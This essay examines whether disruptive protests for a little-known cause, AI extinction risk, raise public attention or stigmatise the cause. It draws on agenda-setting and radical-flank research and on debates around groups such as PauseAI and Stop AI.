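# Radical Protest for a Little-Known Cause: Does It Raise Attention or Create Stigma?

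## What issue salience and radical flank effects are

Radical protest is protest whose tactics or demands go further than those of most groups working for the same cause. Blockades and hunger strikes are common forms. Organisers usually hope to draw attention to the cause, while critics usually warn that the protest will put the public off. Both effects are harder to trace for a little-known cause than for a well-known one such as civil rights or climate change, where tracing them is already difficult.

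Suppose a passer-by has never heard of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. On his way to work, he sees a dozen protesters sitting in front of an AI company's door, blocking staff from entering. One protester holds a sign about extinction. The passer-by reads it, remembers that he is late, and walks on.

Four things about him may have changed. Awareness is whether he has heard of the issue, and he now has. Salience is how important he thinks it is compared with other issues. Support for the cause is how much he agrees with what the protesters want. Approval is his opinion of the protesters and their actions. People who argue about protest often switch between these, although a pollster would need a separate question for each.

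| | Sample question | What the passer-by might answer that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe: a lot, a little or nothing? | A little. (The day before: nothing.) |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing this country today? | Prices. |
| Support | Would you support or oppose a law to pause work on the most powerful AI systems? | Support, probably. |
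| Approval | Do you approve or disapprove of the people who blocked the company's door? | Disapprove. |

The protest in this example raised awareness, did not increase salience, may have gained some support, and left people with a poor opinion of the protesters. Someone who looked at only one row could call it a success or a failure, depending on the row.

Each measure also has a weakness when the issue is obscure. The salience question in the table is Gallup's long-standing one, which *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* by Maxwell McCombs describes as the usual way to find out what the public is paying attention to. Respondents must name a problem themselves, and most name something large, like the economy or a war, so an issue can go from unknown to widely recognised and still score close to zero. Researchers can instead name the issue and ask how important it is, but then they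 have told the respondent about it. The two approaches can give very different impressions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

Support is hard to measure for a different reason. A pollster who wants to know whether people back a pause on AI development must first explain to some of them why anyone would want one, so the answers partly reflect the explanation. Willingness to help a group is similar to approval of it, and is often called "public support". In two experiments on environmental activists, Shuman and his co-authors measured support by whether participants would give money to a group or join its actions. That is a much higher bar than approving of the group,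 and it differs from backing the policy the group wants. Two studies of "support for the movement" may therefore have measured quite different things.

### How news coverage makes an issue salient

Most people who learn of a blockade do so from the news, so its effect on the public depends largely on how news coverage affects them. Agenda-setting is the process by which coverage of an issue makes people think it matters.

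McCombs and his colleague Donald Shaw ran the first empirical study of it during the 1968 US presidential election and published the results in 1972. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate, what the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much emphasis each campaign issue received in the newspapers, news magazines and television bulletins that reached those voters. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' priorities was +.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

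Such a high figure calls for some caution because it rests on a handful of issues in one town. It also compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that any particular voter changed their mind after reading a newspaper. A single round of interviews also cannot establish whether the media influenced voters or the reverse, since editors may have been covering what their readers already cared about. A decade later, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues still called the evidence mixed in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), and listed the direction of cause among the points in dispute. To test it, they edited television newscasts so that some viewers saw more stories about a given problem. Those viewers generally came to rate the problem as more important, which is better evidence of cause than any correlation.

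More than 300 studies followed the one in Chapel Hill, and by McCombs's count the vast majority of comparisons gave correlations of +.50 or better. Some were weaker, such as the +.39 correlation between four newspapers' coverage and voters' priorities in a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, near Tokyo. The effect looks real, but usually much smaller than in Chapel Hill.

News coverage influences some people's views of which issues are important more than others', and this difference is especially relevant to an obscure cause. McCombs explains it by people's "need for orientation", which depends on how relevant a topic seems to them and how uncertain they are about it. People who find a topic irrelevant have a low need. Those who find it relevant have a moderate need if they feel they already understand it and a high need if they are unsure about it. The correlation between the issues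 on television and the issues people thought important was +.05 in the low-need group, +.41 in the moderate group and +.55 in the high group. For newspapers, the figures were +.29, +.59 and +.68.

The passer-by is about as uncertain of AI risk as a person can be. If he decides that it might affect him or his children, he belongs with the people on whom coverage works best. If it strikes him as somebody else's science fiction, he belongs with those on whom it hardly works at all, however many blockades make the news. Sheer volume does not settle the matter: McCombs points to the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which got enormous coverage and which most Americans nonetheless judged irrelevant to how well the president was governing. (His figures come from election issues, most of which voters had at least heard of, so carrying them over to a wholly unknown issue is an extrapolation.)

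Coverage also affects what people think an issue consists of. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field moved on from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes. In this process, called second-level agenda-setting, coverage makes some features of an issue more prominent in people's minds than others. McCombs cites a study of six aspects of a plan to build a large artificial lake in Indiana. The emphasis local newspapers gave to each aspect correlated at +.71 with its prominence in residents' minds. A journalist covering the blockade could focus on why some researchers fear advanced AI, or on the police, the delays and what the protesters were wearing. The two reports might raise awareness equally but leave readers with quite different ideas of what AI risk is.

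### How radicals affect moderates

Most causes have several groups, and one group's actions can help or hurt the others. The radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its moderate groups. A radical flank effect is the change, good or bad, that the flank causes in the moderates' support or success.

In his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines, who made the first systematic study of the subject, explains that whether a group is called radical depends on how legitimate outside audiences find its aims, rhetoric and tactics. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which fought segregation largely through the courts, once struck many white Americans as radical. By the mid-1960s it was seen as the respectable option, though its demands had changed much less than the groups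 it competed with had.

In a positive radical flank effect, the moderates gain because they look reasonable next to the radicals, or because the radicals cause a crisis that officials try to end by dealing with the moderates. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) give the example of American labour, where collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised. In a negative effect, the radicals undermine the moderates' position. Both effects can occur in the same movement. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on American anti-abortion groups which found that moderate organisations could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once those groups turned to violence.

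Haines tested the idea with money. If militancy had produced a white backlash against the whole civil rights movement, he reasoned, outsiders should have stopped giving to the moderates. If it had made the moderates more attractive, their outside income should have risen. He collected figures for 1952 to 1970 on seven organisations, which he ranked from moderate to radical:

1. National Urban League
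2. NAACP
3. Legal Defense and Educational Fund
4. Southern Regional Council
5. Southern Christian Leadership Conference (Martin Luther King's organisation)
6. Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
7. Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC)

The political scientist Mary Nell Morgan summarises the findings in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), her review of the resulting book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, income for the movement as a whole grew dramatically during the 1960s, and income for SNCC and CORE generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding. He also based his argument on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met old demands of the moderate groups and which Congress passed during a racial crisis.

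The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Morgan points out that 46% of the income data was estimated or missing. She also objects that the income figures do not include the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose appeal is supposed to have driven white Americans towards the moderates.

Another problem is that a group's share of donations may not show whether donors prefer moderates. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014) describes how the philanthropist Stephen Currier gathered wealthy donors for breakfast in New York in mid-1963. Pledges at that breakfast and soon afterwards came to $565,000, and Currier's joint fund had raised about $1.6 million by the time it closed in 1966. SNCC's leader John Lewis recalled that his group got $15,000 while every other group got at least $100,000. SNCC's small share mostly reflected how poor it already was, rather than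 donors rewarding moderation, because the organisations divided the money among themselves by a formula based on each group's existing budget. King's organisation was among those that did well, and it had just led the Birmingham campaign, in which police turned dogs and water cannon on marching children.

The timing is ambiguous too. Currier held the breakfast after an assassin had killed the NAACP's Medgar Evers and bombs had gone off in Birmingham. One speaker recalled that the audience had until then been "largely oblivious to the problems" of Black Americans. Donors may have given because militants made the moderates look sensible. They may also have given because the news from the South appalled them, in which case any group working on the problem stood to gain. Haines's rising totals fit both explanations. The fall in SNCC's and CORE's income after 1965 fits the first better, as does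 the fact that the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants of the late 1960s went to the Urban League and the NAACP, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

### Causes that few people know

By the time donors attended Currier's breakfasts, Americans who read a newspaper already knew about the civil rights movement. Findings from such a well-known movement may not fully apply to a little-known cause. A simple grid and its examples, both from Apollo Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023), help show why.

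| | Low public support | High public support |
|---|---|---|
| **Low awareness** | Farmed animal advocacy | Traffic safety |
| **High awareness** | Opposition to vaccination | Climate change |

The examples in the top row are a little loose, because they mix issues people have never heard of with issues they know about and ignore. Everybody has heard of road accidents, but few people think much about traffic safety, so its problem is low salience. Much the same is true of farmed animals. The passer-by fits only with the issues people have never heard of.

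In the bottom row, people have made up their minds about the issue, or at least know a fair amount about it. A driver stuck behind a climate blockade may be furious with the protesters, but he can also judge the issue on years of other information about the climate. He can probably name a more moderate environmental group as well. A radical group can make a moderate one seem reasonable by comparison only to people who have heard of both.

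The passer-by has none of this. In the same half-minute, he learns from the blockade that the issue exists and gets his only picture of the people who care about it. His place in the grid is also uncertain, because "support" in the top row can only mean what people would say if somebody explained the issue to them, and here the protesters are the ones explaining it.

Attention alone does not determine whether people form a favorable or unfavorable opinion. In US presidential elections from 1980 to 1996, McCombs reports, the more coverage a candidate received, the fewer people rated that candidate at the neutral midpoint, with a median correlation of −.90. Some people who heard a lot about a candidate became admirers and others became opponents.

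For a little-known cause, the question is whether people who first learn of the issue through a disruptive protest come to see it as more important, and its demands as more worthy of support, than they otherwise would have.

The answer depends heavily on what would have happened without the protest. The passer-by might have gone on knowing nothing about AI risk, or he might have heard of it a month later from a scientist on the evening news. A protest could easily be better for the cause than no attention at all, but worse than the scientist's appearance. No attention may be the realistic alternative for a small group with no money and no access to broadcasters, but it is much less realistic for a cause that is about to become famous anyway.

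## The case that disruption puts an unknown cause on the agenda

Most obscure causes stay obscure, so people who hold the attention view think disruption helps an unknown cause more by drawing attention than it hurts the cause by provoking dislike. They can admit that blockades are unpopular and still think obscurity is worse.

### What activists say disruption is for

Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had earlier attended a small, brief protest by PauseAI, which frustrated him. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development and forbids its members to break the law. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi says protesters put pressure on a company by "getting some immediate attention, by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

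*Alistair's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fuller version of the theory, in which disruption brings publicity and moral outrage, which set an agenda and make people "think about an idea they weren't previously thinking about". The post borrows from Martin Luther King, who wrote of creating a crisis that forces a community to confront an issue. The comparison is a little loose, because King was writing about Birmingham, where people already knew what segregation was and the city had refused to negotiate over it. Most people who walk past an AI protest have never been asked to do anything about the issue.

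Activists want more than attention from disruption. Stop AI's founders were both involved in PauseAI until the head of its American branch threw them out in a dispute over law-breaking, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Before the new group's sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, one of its organisers wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that a small barricade could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" while "raising public attention". The same announcement makes the much bolder claim that a few people could stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. In April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, gave Fortune another reason, which was that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". A barricade could attract publicity without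 slowing the company down at all, so someone judging the attention view can leave these other aims aside.

### Protest as a resource for the powerless

In *Protest as a Political Resource*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1968) used his studies of rent strikes and other protests by poor and Black Americans to explain how publicity might turn into influence. He saw their problem as one of bargaining. A city government makes concessions to people who can offer or withhold something it needs, and these groups had very little to offer or withhold.

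Fifteen people who sit down uninvited in a mayor's office cannot make the mayor do anything, but they may reach people whose opinion he worries about, such as voters or established civic groups. Lipsky calls these people third parties. The protesters stage something unusual, journalists report it along with the demand, and the third parties react. The mayor then responds to their reaction, or to the one he expects. This gives the protesters a new bargaining resource.

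The theory suits an unknown cause because it does not require the third parties to share the protesters' aims beforehand. Lipsky treats cases where they do separately, as alliance formation. Under the theory, protesters also depend completely on journalists. If no editor thinks the sit-in worth reporting, the third parties never hear about it.

Lipsky was pessimistic about how often this works. A protest leader has to satisfy four audiences at once: the group's own members, journalists, third parties and the target. Angry language may get the leader on television and then keep him out of the meeting where officials decide what to do. Officials can also calm the third parties without giving the protesters much. They can tour the slum with reporters, repair the worst building or commission a study, knowing that the protest group may have dissolved by the time the study appears. Shock also wears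 off. Lipsky concluded that powerless groups usually cannot depend on third parties and need resources of their own to achieve lasting success. His theory probably supports only the claim that disruption can win a group a hearing.

### The argument and its weak points

The attention view rests on five premises.

1. *Attention is scarce.* People cannot follow every issue. Studies that rank the public's concerns usually cover only about seven, according to Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, because people cannot recall many more. A new cause that wants to be among them has to push out something like crime or inflation.

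This is a good reason to expect salience to be hard to win, but a weaker reason to expect awareness to be. The passer-by can learn that AI risk exists without forgetting about prices. If a cause only needs awareness for now, it faces less competition and may not need a blockade.

2. *Groups without money or office cannot buy attention.* In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour a pro-AI agenda. Protest groups are chronically short of money, as an article by the research organisation Social Change Lab, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, points out.

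The premise is true of Stop AI but only partly true of AI risk, because a cause can have assets that its protesters lack. People worried about AI risk have worked inside AI companies and governments, and Transformer credits this insider approach with results such as the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, got into the news by saying that he feared for humanity. Defenders of protest reply that neither success lasted, since the Trump administration rescinded the order and the news moved on from Hinton.

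3. *Disruption gets covered when orderly protest does not.* Reporters want something new and dramatic. In 1967 Floyd McKissick, the head of CORE, complained that the white press would quote a Black leader only if he attacked another Black man or sounded extreme. An orderly protest by a few people offers a reporter very little, and PauseAI's American protests are often tiny. Their organiser, Holly Elmore, says that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

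Lipsky observed that television might use thirty seconds of a half-hour press conference, and would probably choose the immediate events over the background. Viewers who have never heard of the cause may therefore learn that somebody blocked a door, but not why.

Disruption may also be unnecessary. In 1966, young children and their parents made a hard bus journey from Mississippi to Washington to protest against a threat to funding for Head Start, a preschool programme. Lipsky thought the courage and expense of the trip won them respect and visibility that a protest at home might not have won. A hunger strike could work the same way by showing how much the protesters are willing to bear.

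4. *An unknown cause has little support to lose.* A famous movement can lose donors, allies and points in the polls. A cause that nobody has heard of has none of these.

A little-known cause may still have people who would agree with it if they heard the case from someone they trusted, and a bad introduction could lose them. AI protesters believe there are many such people. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US calls a pause "broadly popular with the US public". In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The more sympathetic people there are, the more potential supporters a protest could alienate. Trazzi would answer that sympathy achieves nothing until people act on it. He sees the task as telling people that they can press their representatives, rather than persuading people to agree.

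Any harm from a protest may also fall on groups other than the protesters. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, warns that a popular campaign "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". A group that no minister will meet risks little by blocking a door, but an organisation that advises ministers could lose a good deal from a blockade it had no say in. The premise works best for a cause with no hidden sympathisers and no insiders, and AI risk seems to have both.

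5. *People can dislike the protesters and still take up the issue.* Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but her organisation credits it with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress. (Insulate Britain itself said that its direct action had failed to achieve its goals.) Radical protest can help, she told Transformer, when it "raises the salience of a topic and all boats rise".

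Lipsky's theory allows for this, because third parties need not like the protesters if their reaction pushes the target towards a concession. But annoyed commuters can instead push the authorities to make arrests. The target can encourage this by describing the protesters as criminals or cranks, and officials and companies usually have better access to the press. Rogers accepts that the effect can be negative, particularly after violence, when the whole movement "feels tarnished".

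The argument depends most on the fifth premise. If it is false, the attention described in the first three premises becomes a reason to avoid disruption, because more people would hear of the cause and think badly of it. Only studies of what people think after real or simulated protests can show whether the premise is true.

### Why coverage may work best on unfamiliar issues

Defenders of the attention view can also cite some research suggesting that news coverage does more for an obscure issue than for a familiar one. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that the media influence opinion about an issue more when it is less "obtrusive" and has been prominent in the news for less time. Obtrusive issues are those that people experience directly. Shoppers notice rising prices whether or not the news mentions them, whereas most people know about foreign policy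 only from the media. By this standard, news coverage should strongly influence opinion about AI risk, which is new to most people and not something they encounter in daily life.

Zucker found that coverage affected public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about the cost of living, unemployment or crime. Winter and colleagues describe a similar later result by Chaim Eyal, who at first found no relationship between news coverage and public concern across eleven issues in the 1976 US presidential campaign. When he separated the issues, he found positive correlations for the unobtrusive ones and negative correlations for the obtrusive ones, which had cancelled each other out.

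Winter and colleagues compared front pages of the *Toronto Star* with Canadian polls. Concern about national unity, which at the time mostly affected Quebec, closely followed coverage over several months. Concern about inflation matched coverage only in the month just before each poll. But they had only four polls, and with so few data points, very high correlations can easily arise by chance. They also counted unemployment as fairly unobtrusive because it mainly affects the unemployed, whereas Zucker had classed it as obtrusive, which suggests that the distinction is less clear than it looks.

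David Weaver's work on need for orientation offers a psychological explanation. He and McCombs introduced the idea in a study of voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, during the 1972 presidential election. Voters with a high need for orientation, whose priorities matched the media's most closely, also turned to the news more. McCombs reports that 74% of them often used newspapers, television and news magazines for political information, compared with 54% of voters with a low need.

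Weaver's research used party loyalty to measure uncertainty. *Need for Orientation and Attribute Agenda-Setting During a U.S. Election Campaign* (Camaj and Weaver, 2013) continued this practice, counting strong Democrats and strong Republicans as certain and everyone else as uncertain. An independent who had followed the news for forty years would have counted as uncertain, but in a very different sense from the passer-by.

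Need for orientation also complicates the attention view. In the Indiana lake study, the match between the newspaper's and residents' pictures of the project was .77 among people with a high need for orientation and .26 among those with a low need. The people most open to hearing about a new issue may be the most likely to adopt whatever picture of it the journalist chose. The evidence for this is thin, though, because Camaj and Weaver found no such pattern in how voters saw the candidates in 2008.

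Newer work has challenged the idea of obtrusiveness. Zhang (2021), in *What I tweet is not what I think*, compared news with survey answers and tweets around the 2020 US election and found stronger effects on obtrusive issues, the reverse of Zucker's result. An experiment with about 4,000 Belgians by Walgrave et al. (2009), in *Preceding issue salience and agenda-setting*, may explain why the findings conflict. They added a fake item of under a minute, in which party leaders talked about one of six issues, to a real evening news programme. Concern about defence, which participants had ranked last of 20 issues, rose the most, by 0.28 from a base of 2.2 on a five-point scale. Concern about climate change, which was just as remote from daily life but which participants already cared a lot about, stayed the same. Concern about taxes and family policy, which people do encounter daily, rose somewhat.

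The gains depended on how little people had cared about an issue beforehand. That is encouraging for an unknown cause, which starts as a low priority for everyone, although even the Belgians who ranked defence last had heard of defence as an issue. The gain for defence lasted at least two months, but most of the other gains had disappeared by then.

Walgrave et al.'s finding also seems to contradict Weaver's, in which the news affected the least interested voters least. The difference may be that Walgrave et al. made sure their participants watched. They point out that people ordinarily skip news about things they don't care about. A blockade can overcome this for the people standing in front of it, but the far larger number who might read about it that evening can still skip the story.

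## The case that disruption fixes a bad first impression

People who hold the first-impression view usually accept that a blockade gets a stranger's attention. They object that he learns about the cause from people he is likely to distrust, which makes him harder to persuade long after he has forgotten being late for work. The argument has five premises.

1. People with no opinion on an issue judge it largely by who speaks for it.
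2. At a disruptive protest, people notice the protesters more than their argument.
3. People apply their opinion of the protesters to everyone else who works on the cause, including moderates and experts.
4. That opinion colours how they interpret whatever they hear about the cause later.
5. A cause gets only one introduction, so a bad one is hard to undo.

A bad first impression does little harm if people forget the protesters within a week, or change their minds as soon as a scientist explains the issue.

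### Judging a cause by who speaks for it

A passer-by cannot work out for himself whether advanced AI might escape human control, but he can guess whether the people telling him so are knowledgeable, honest and impartial. The clues he uses, such as their clothes, slogans and behaviour, are called source cues.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested how much these cues matter. The vaccine, then fairly new, protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. About 250 of the 1,538 American participants rated its risks and benefits without reading any arguments, and about 250 others first read unsigned arguments for and against making it compulsory for schoolgirls. The rest read opposing arguments from fictional experts designed to seem to hold particular values. The unsigned arguments drove people with opposing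 values further apart. When the arguments came from experts, the gap grew or shrank depending on which side participants heard from the expert who seemed to share their values. *Cultural Advocacy of HPV Vaccine* (2007), a blog post about the study, adds that people are especially likely to listen to experts they trust when an issue is new, but presents this as common knowledge, not as a finding.

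By this reasoning, protesters can also make a good first impression. A nurse on her way to a shift might well trust nurses sitting in front of the door. The first-impression view therefore holds only if most onlookers see protesters as different from themselves and less trustworthy.

In a five-part study summarised in Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Nadia Bashir and colleagues found some evidence that negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists make people less willing to associate with activists or do what they recommend. Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* quotes the most relevant result, that a "typical" environmentalist motivated people less than an untypical one or a person the researchers had not described. The researchers also warned, in a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, that "seemingly zealous dedication" can put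 people off, which is a problem for hunger strikers who hope that sacrifice will earn respect. But participants presumably already had a picture of environmentalists. Few people have one of a typical AI protester, so they would have to base it on protesters in general.

He also learns far more about the protesters than about their reasons, which get a few words on a sign. News coverage can make this worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office pictured a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner about jobs. Activists may also contribute. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that activism tends to stir up enmity because dramatic stories about enemies attract attention.

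### How the label spreads to moderates and experts

Guilt by association would work in stages. A month after the blockade, the passer-by hears that a professor also worries about extinction from AI. The protesters are the only other people he has heard say this, so he groups the professor with them. Some professors expect this and don't speak in public. Officials avoid meetings on the subject, and funders choose safer projects. They don't have to think the protesters are wrong, only to expect that other people will. The protesters then make up more of what the public sees of the cause, so the next stranger is even more likely to hear about it from them.

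This is plausible but hard to observe, since nobody records which letters professors decline to sign. There are small signs of it. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that, Transformer reported, supposedly came from a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI issued a statement condemning violence. PauseAI, a separate group, did the same, presumably because it expected some people to confuse the two.

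Opponents can also spread the label on purpose. *You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* warns that if one leading figure in AI safety takes a partisan stance on another issue, the AI industry can use that stance to dismiss everyone in the field.

### Whether a cause gets a second introduction

The first-impression view predicts that the passer-by will not judge the professor on the evidence, partly because of the primacy effect, the tendency of early information to weigh more in a judgement than later information. Another reason is biased assimilation, in which people believe evidence that fits their existing views and dismiss the rest. Kahan and colleagues used it to explain why balanced arguments about the vaccine made their participants disagree more. But those participants were defending values they had probably held for years, whereas the passer-by formed his impression in half a minute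 and may drop it.

The best real-world case that an introduction matters also concerns vaccines. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, compare the HPV vaccine with the one for hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. American health officials recommended both for universal use. State health boards made the hepatitis B vaccine compulsory for school with little publicity and no real opposition, and over 90% of young teenagers had received it by the time of the HPV vaccine dispute.

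The HPV vaccine's manufacturer, Merck, took a different route. It sought fast approval, which it got in 2006 for women and girls only, and then paid for a national lobbying campaign to make the vaccine compulsory. It partnered with a women's group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Magazines ran headlines about promiscuity. Dozens of state legislatures considered a law requiring the vaccine, and all but one rejected it. A decade later, vaccination rates were still below official targets. Kahan and Landrum think parents would otherwise have heard about the vaccine from their children's doctors, whom they trusted, rather than through a fight between political camps.

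This comparison covers only two vaccines, and neither case involved disruptive protest. Religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine if legislatures did not make it compulsory, so they may have been reacting to the demand rather than to the people making it. The damage also wasn't permanent everywhere, since Rhode Island made the vaccine compulsory in 2015 through the ordinary administrative process. Merck could have taken a quieter route from the start, but a small protest group may not have that option.

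### The argument on LessWrong

Much of the debate about AI protests has taken place on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. In an early 2025 post there, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Thane Ruthenis argued that campaigners should concentrate on the general public, most of whom had no opinion about AI risk. But he thought PauseAI was protesting too early. He reasoned that people are easiest to persuade when they know little about a subject, and that the first attempt works best because a failed one leaves them knowing more and harder to persuade. Protests, he argued, would make "those crazy fringe protestors" most people's first exposure to the issue.

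In the comments he explained why an unfamiliar cause should make this worse. He thinks people are instinctively wary of any organised group gathered to oppose something, especially when they don't know the cause or find it weird, because a weird group is unpredictable and might be dangerous. A hostile news article could easily turn that wariness into dislike by comparing the group to vandals. People watching a protest also can't follow links to find out which experts agree, as they could with a flyer.

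Holly Elmore replied that the fear of backfire was "baseless" and that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. When Ruthenis asked for her evidence, she said that no good dataset existed, that historical cases had too many uncontrolled variables, and that she was confident in her own model of social change. His main evidence was that many people on LessWrong shared his worry, which is weak evidence about the general public.

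Another PauseAI member, who had handed out flyers, reported that between a quarter and a half of people were open to the idea of extinction risk or had already heard of it. The initial scepticism came mostly from people who thought the campaigners were in favour of AI. That is encouraging, but protesters who block a door mostly don't get to have the conversations that handing out flyers allows. The same member recalled seeing climate protesters and thinking that their cause was good but their methods were not. Someone can react like that only if they already have an opinion about climate change.

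*Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism*, another LessWrong post, makes a harsher case. Its writer shares PauseAI's goal and accepts that the group's members do nothing destructive, but objects that they borrow the look of groups that damage artworks and block roads, and argues that the public increasingly distrusts anyone who looks like an activist. The post cites no surveys, and one commenter called it "too shallow" to change their mind. Defenders of protest can answer that people mostly judge marchers by whether they agree with them. That may be true of a march about a war or a tax, but the passer-by has no view on AI risk, so the look of the protest may count for more.

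### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objects to building any popular movement, polite or not. He expects people to blame everyone in AI safety for the movement's worst moments, because only a small expert audience knows the field's arguments and history. The movement would be more visible than any of the experts' work, so it would shape what most people think AI safety is. The field's political opponents would also exploit every mistake, and shared funders would make it easy for them to link a protest group to a policy institute.

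Leicht's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had given money to AI safety before his company collapsed in 2022. Leicht says the field was badly hurt, and that visible protests tend to get more coverage than that story did. The claim about coverage is hard to believe of FTX's collapse itself, but it may be true of the link to AI safety. The field also survived the damage, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI less than a year after the collapse.

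Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates if the public can clearly tell them apart, but thinks this is very unlikely when the same circle of people set up both. He also disputes the idea that an obscure cause has little support to lose. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because the opposition to the ban looked genuine. If AI safety groups had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured.

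He therefore advises funders to dissociate themselves from movement-building and prefers narrow groups, such as artists or young people, that nobody would associate with AI safety. Funders who followed this advice would distance themselves from activists whether or not the public thought badly of them, so fear of stigma alone can isolate a group.

Leicht has since extended the argument. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht (2026) points out that moderate Democrats rejected the whole idea within hours instead of offering a gentler version, so the radicals had no friendly moderates to help, though a few hours is a short time to judge that. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) goes further and argues that policies needing precision, such as AI safety rules, do better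 out of the limelight. This is a different objection from the first-impression view, because it implies that even a charming protest could do harm.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway and that people worried about extinction should join and steer it. Leicht answered in the comments that he also expects the movement to happen, but fears that these people have enough influence to damage their own position by joining and too little to change the movement's demands. The response was that such a narrow range of influence is unlikely, and that "pause AI" is an obvious enough idea to spread without them. If so, strangers will hear about AI risk from protesters anyway, and staying away will not protect the people worried about extinction.

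In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) recalls that people warned his organisation, ControlAI, of "downside risks" if it campaigned openly about extinction. It has since briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have backed its campaign. This is good evidence that the subject does not scare politicians off. But ControlAI approached them with emails and briefings, as someone who held the first-impression view would have advised.

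### What the view predicts

*Activist's Dilemma* found in experiments that extreme protests usually lowered support for both the movement and its cause. Both sides can accept this result because the causes included familiar ones such as abortion and animal rights. The first-impression view makes the more specific prediction that the same protest does more harm when fewer people have heard of the issue.

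Suppose the passer-by and a colleague who has read about AI risk for years both walk past the blockade. The colleague already knows a lot about the issue, so the blockade should hardly change her opinion of it. The passer-by's opinion should fall further below what it would have been if he had first heard of the issue another way. On the attention view, the largest benefit also comes from reaching him, because he is the one who learns something new.

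The harm should also persist. If a scientist explains AI risk on the news a month later, the passer-by should be harder to convince than a similar man who took another street to work and had never heard of AI risk. A survey on the evening of the blockade could not show whether the harm lasts, because irritation at the delay would look much the same as a lasting prejudice against the cause.

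## Where the two views disagree

People who hold the two views can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a protest worked, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 know about a cause; 60 of them favour it and 40 oppose it. After a disruptive protest makes the news, 400 people know about the cause and 40% of them favour it. It now has 160 supporters, up from 60, but it also has 240 opponents, up from 40. If the same 400 people had heard about the cause in a gentler way, perhaps from a local doctor, 60% of them might have favoured it, the same share as among the first 100.

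| | Aware | In favour | Supporters | Opponents | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protest | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| After the protest | 400 | 40% | 160 | 240 | −80 |
| After a gentler introduction | 400 | 60% | 240 | 160 | +80 |

To work out other cases, let *a* be the share of the town that knows about the cause, and *f* the share of those people who favour it. As shares of the whole town:

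supporters = *a* × *f*

balance = *a* × (2*f* − 1)

The balance is the supporters, *a* × *f*, minus the opponents, *a* × (1 − *f*).

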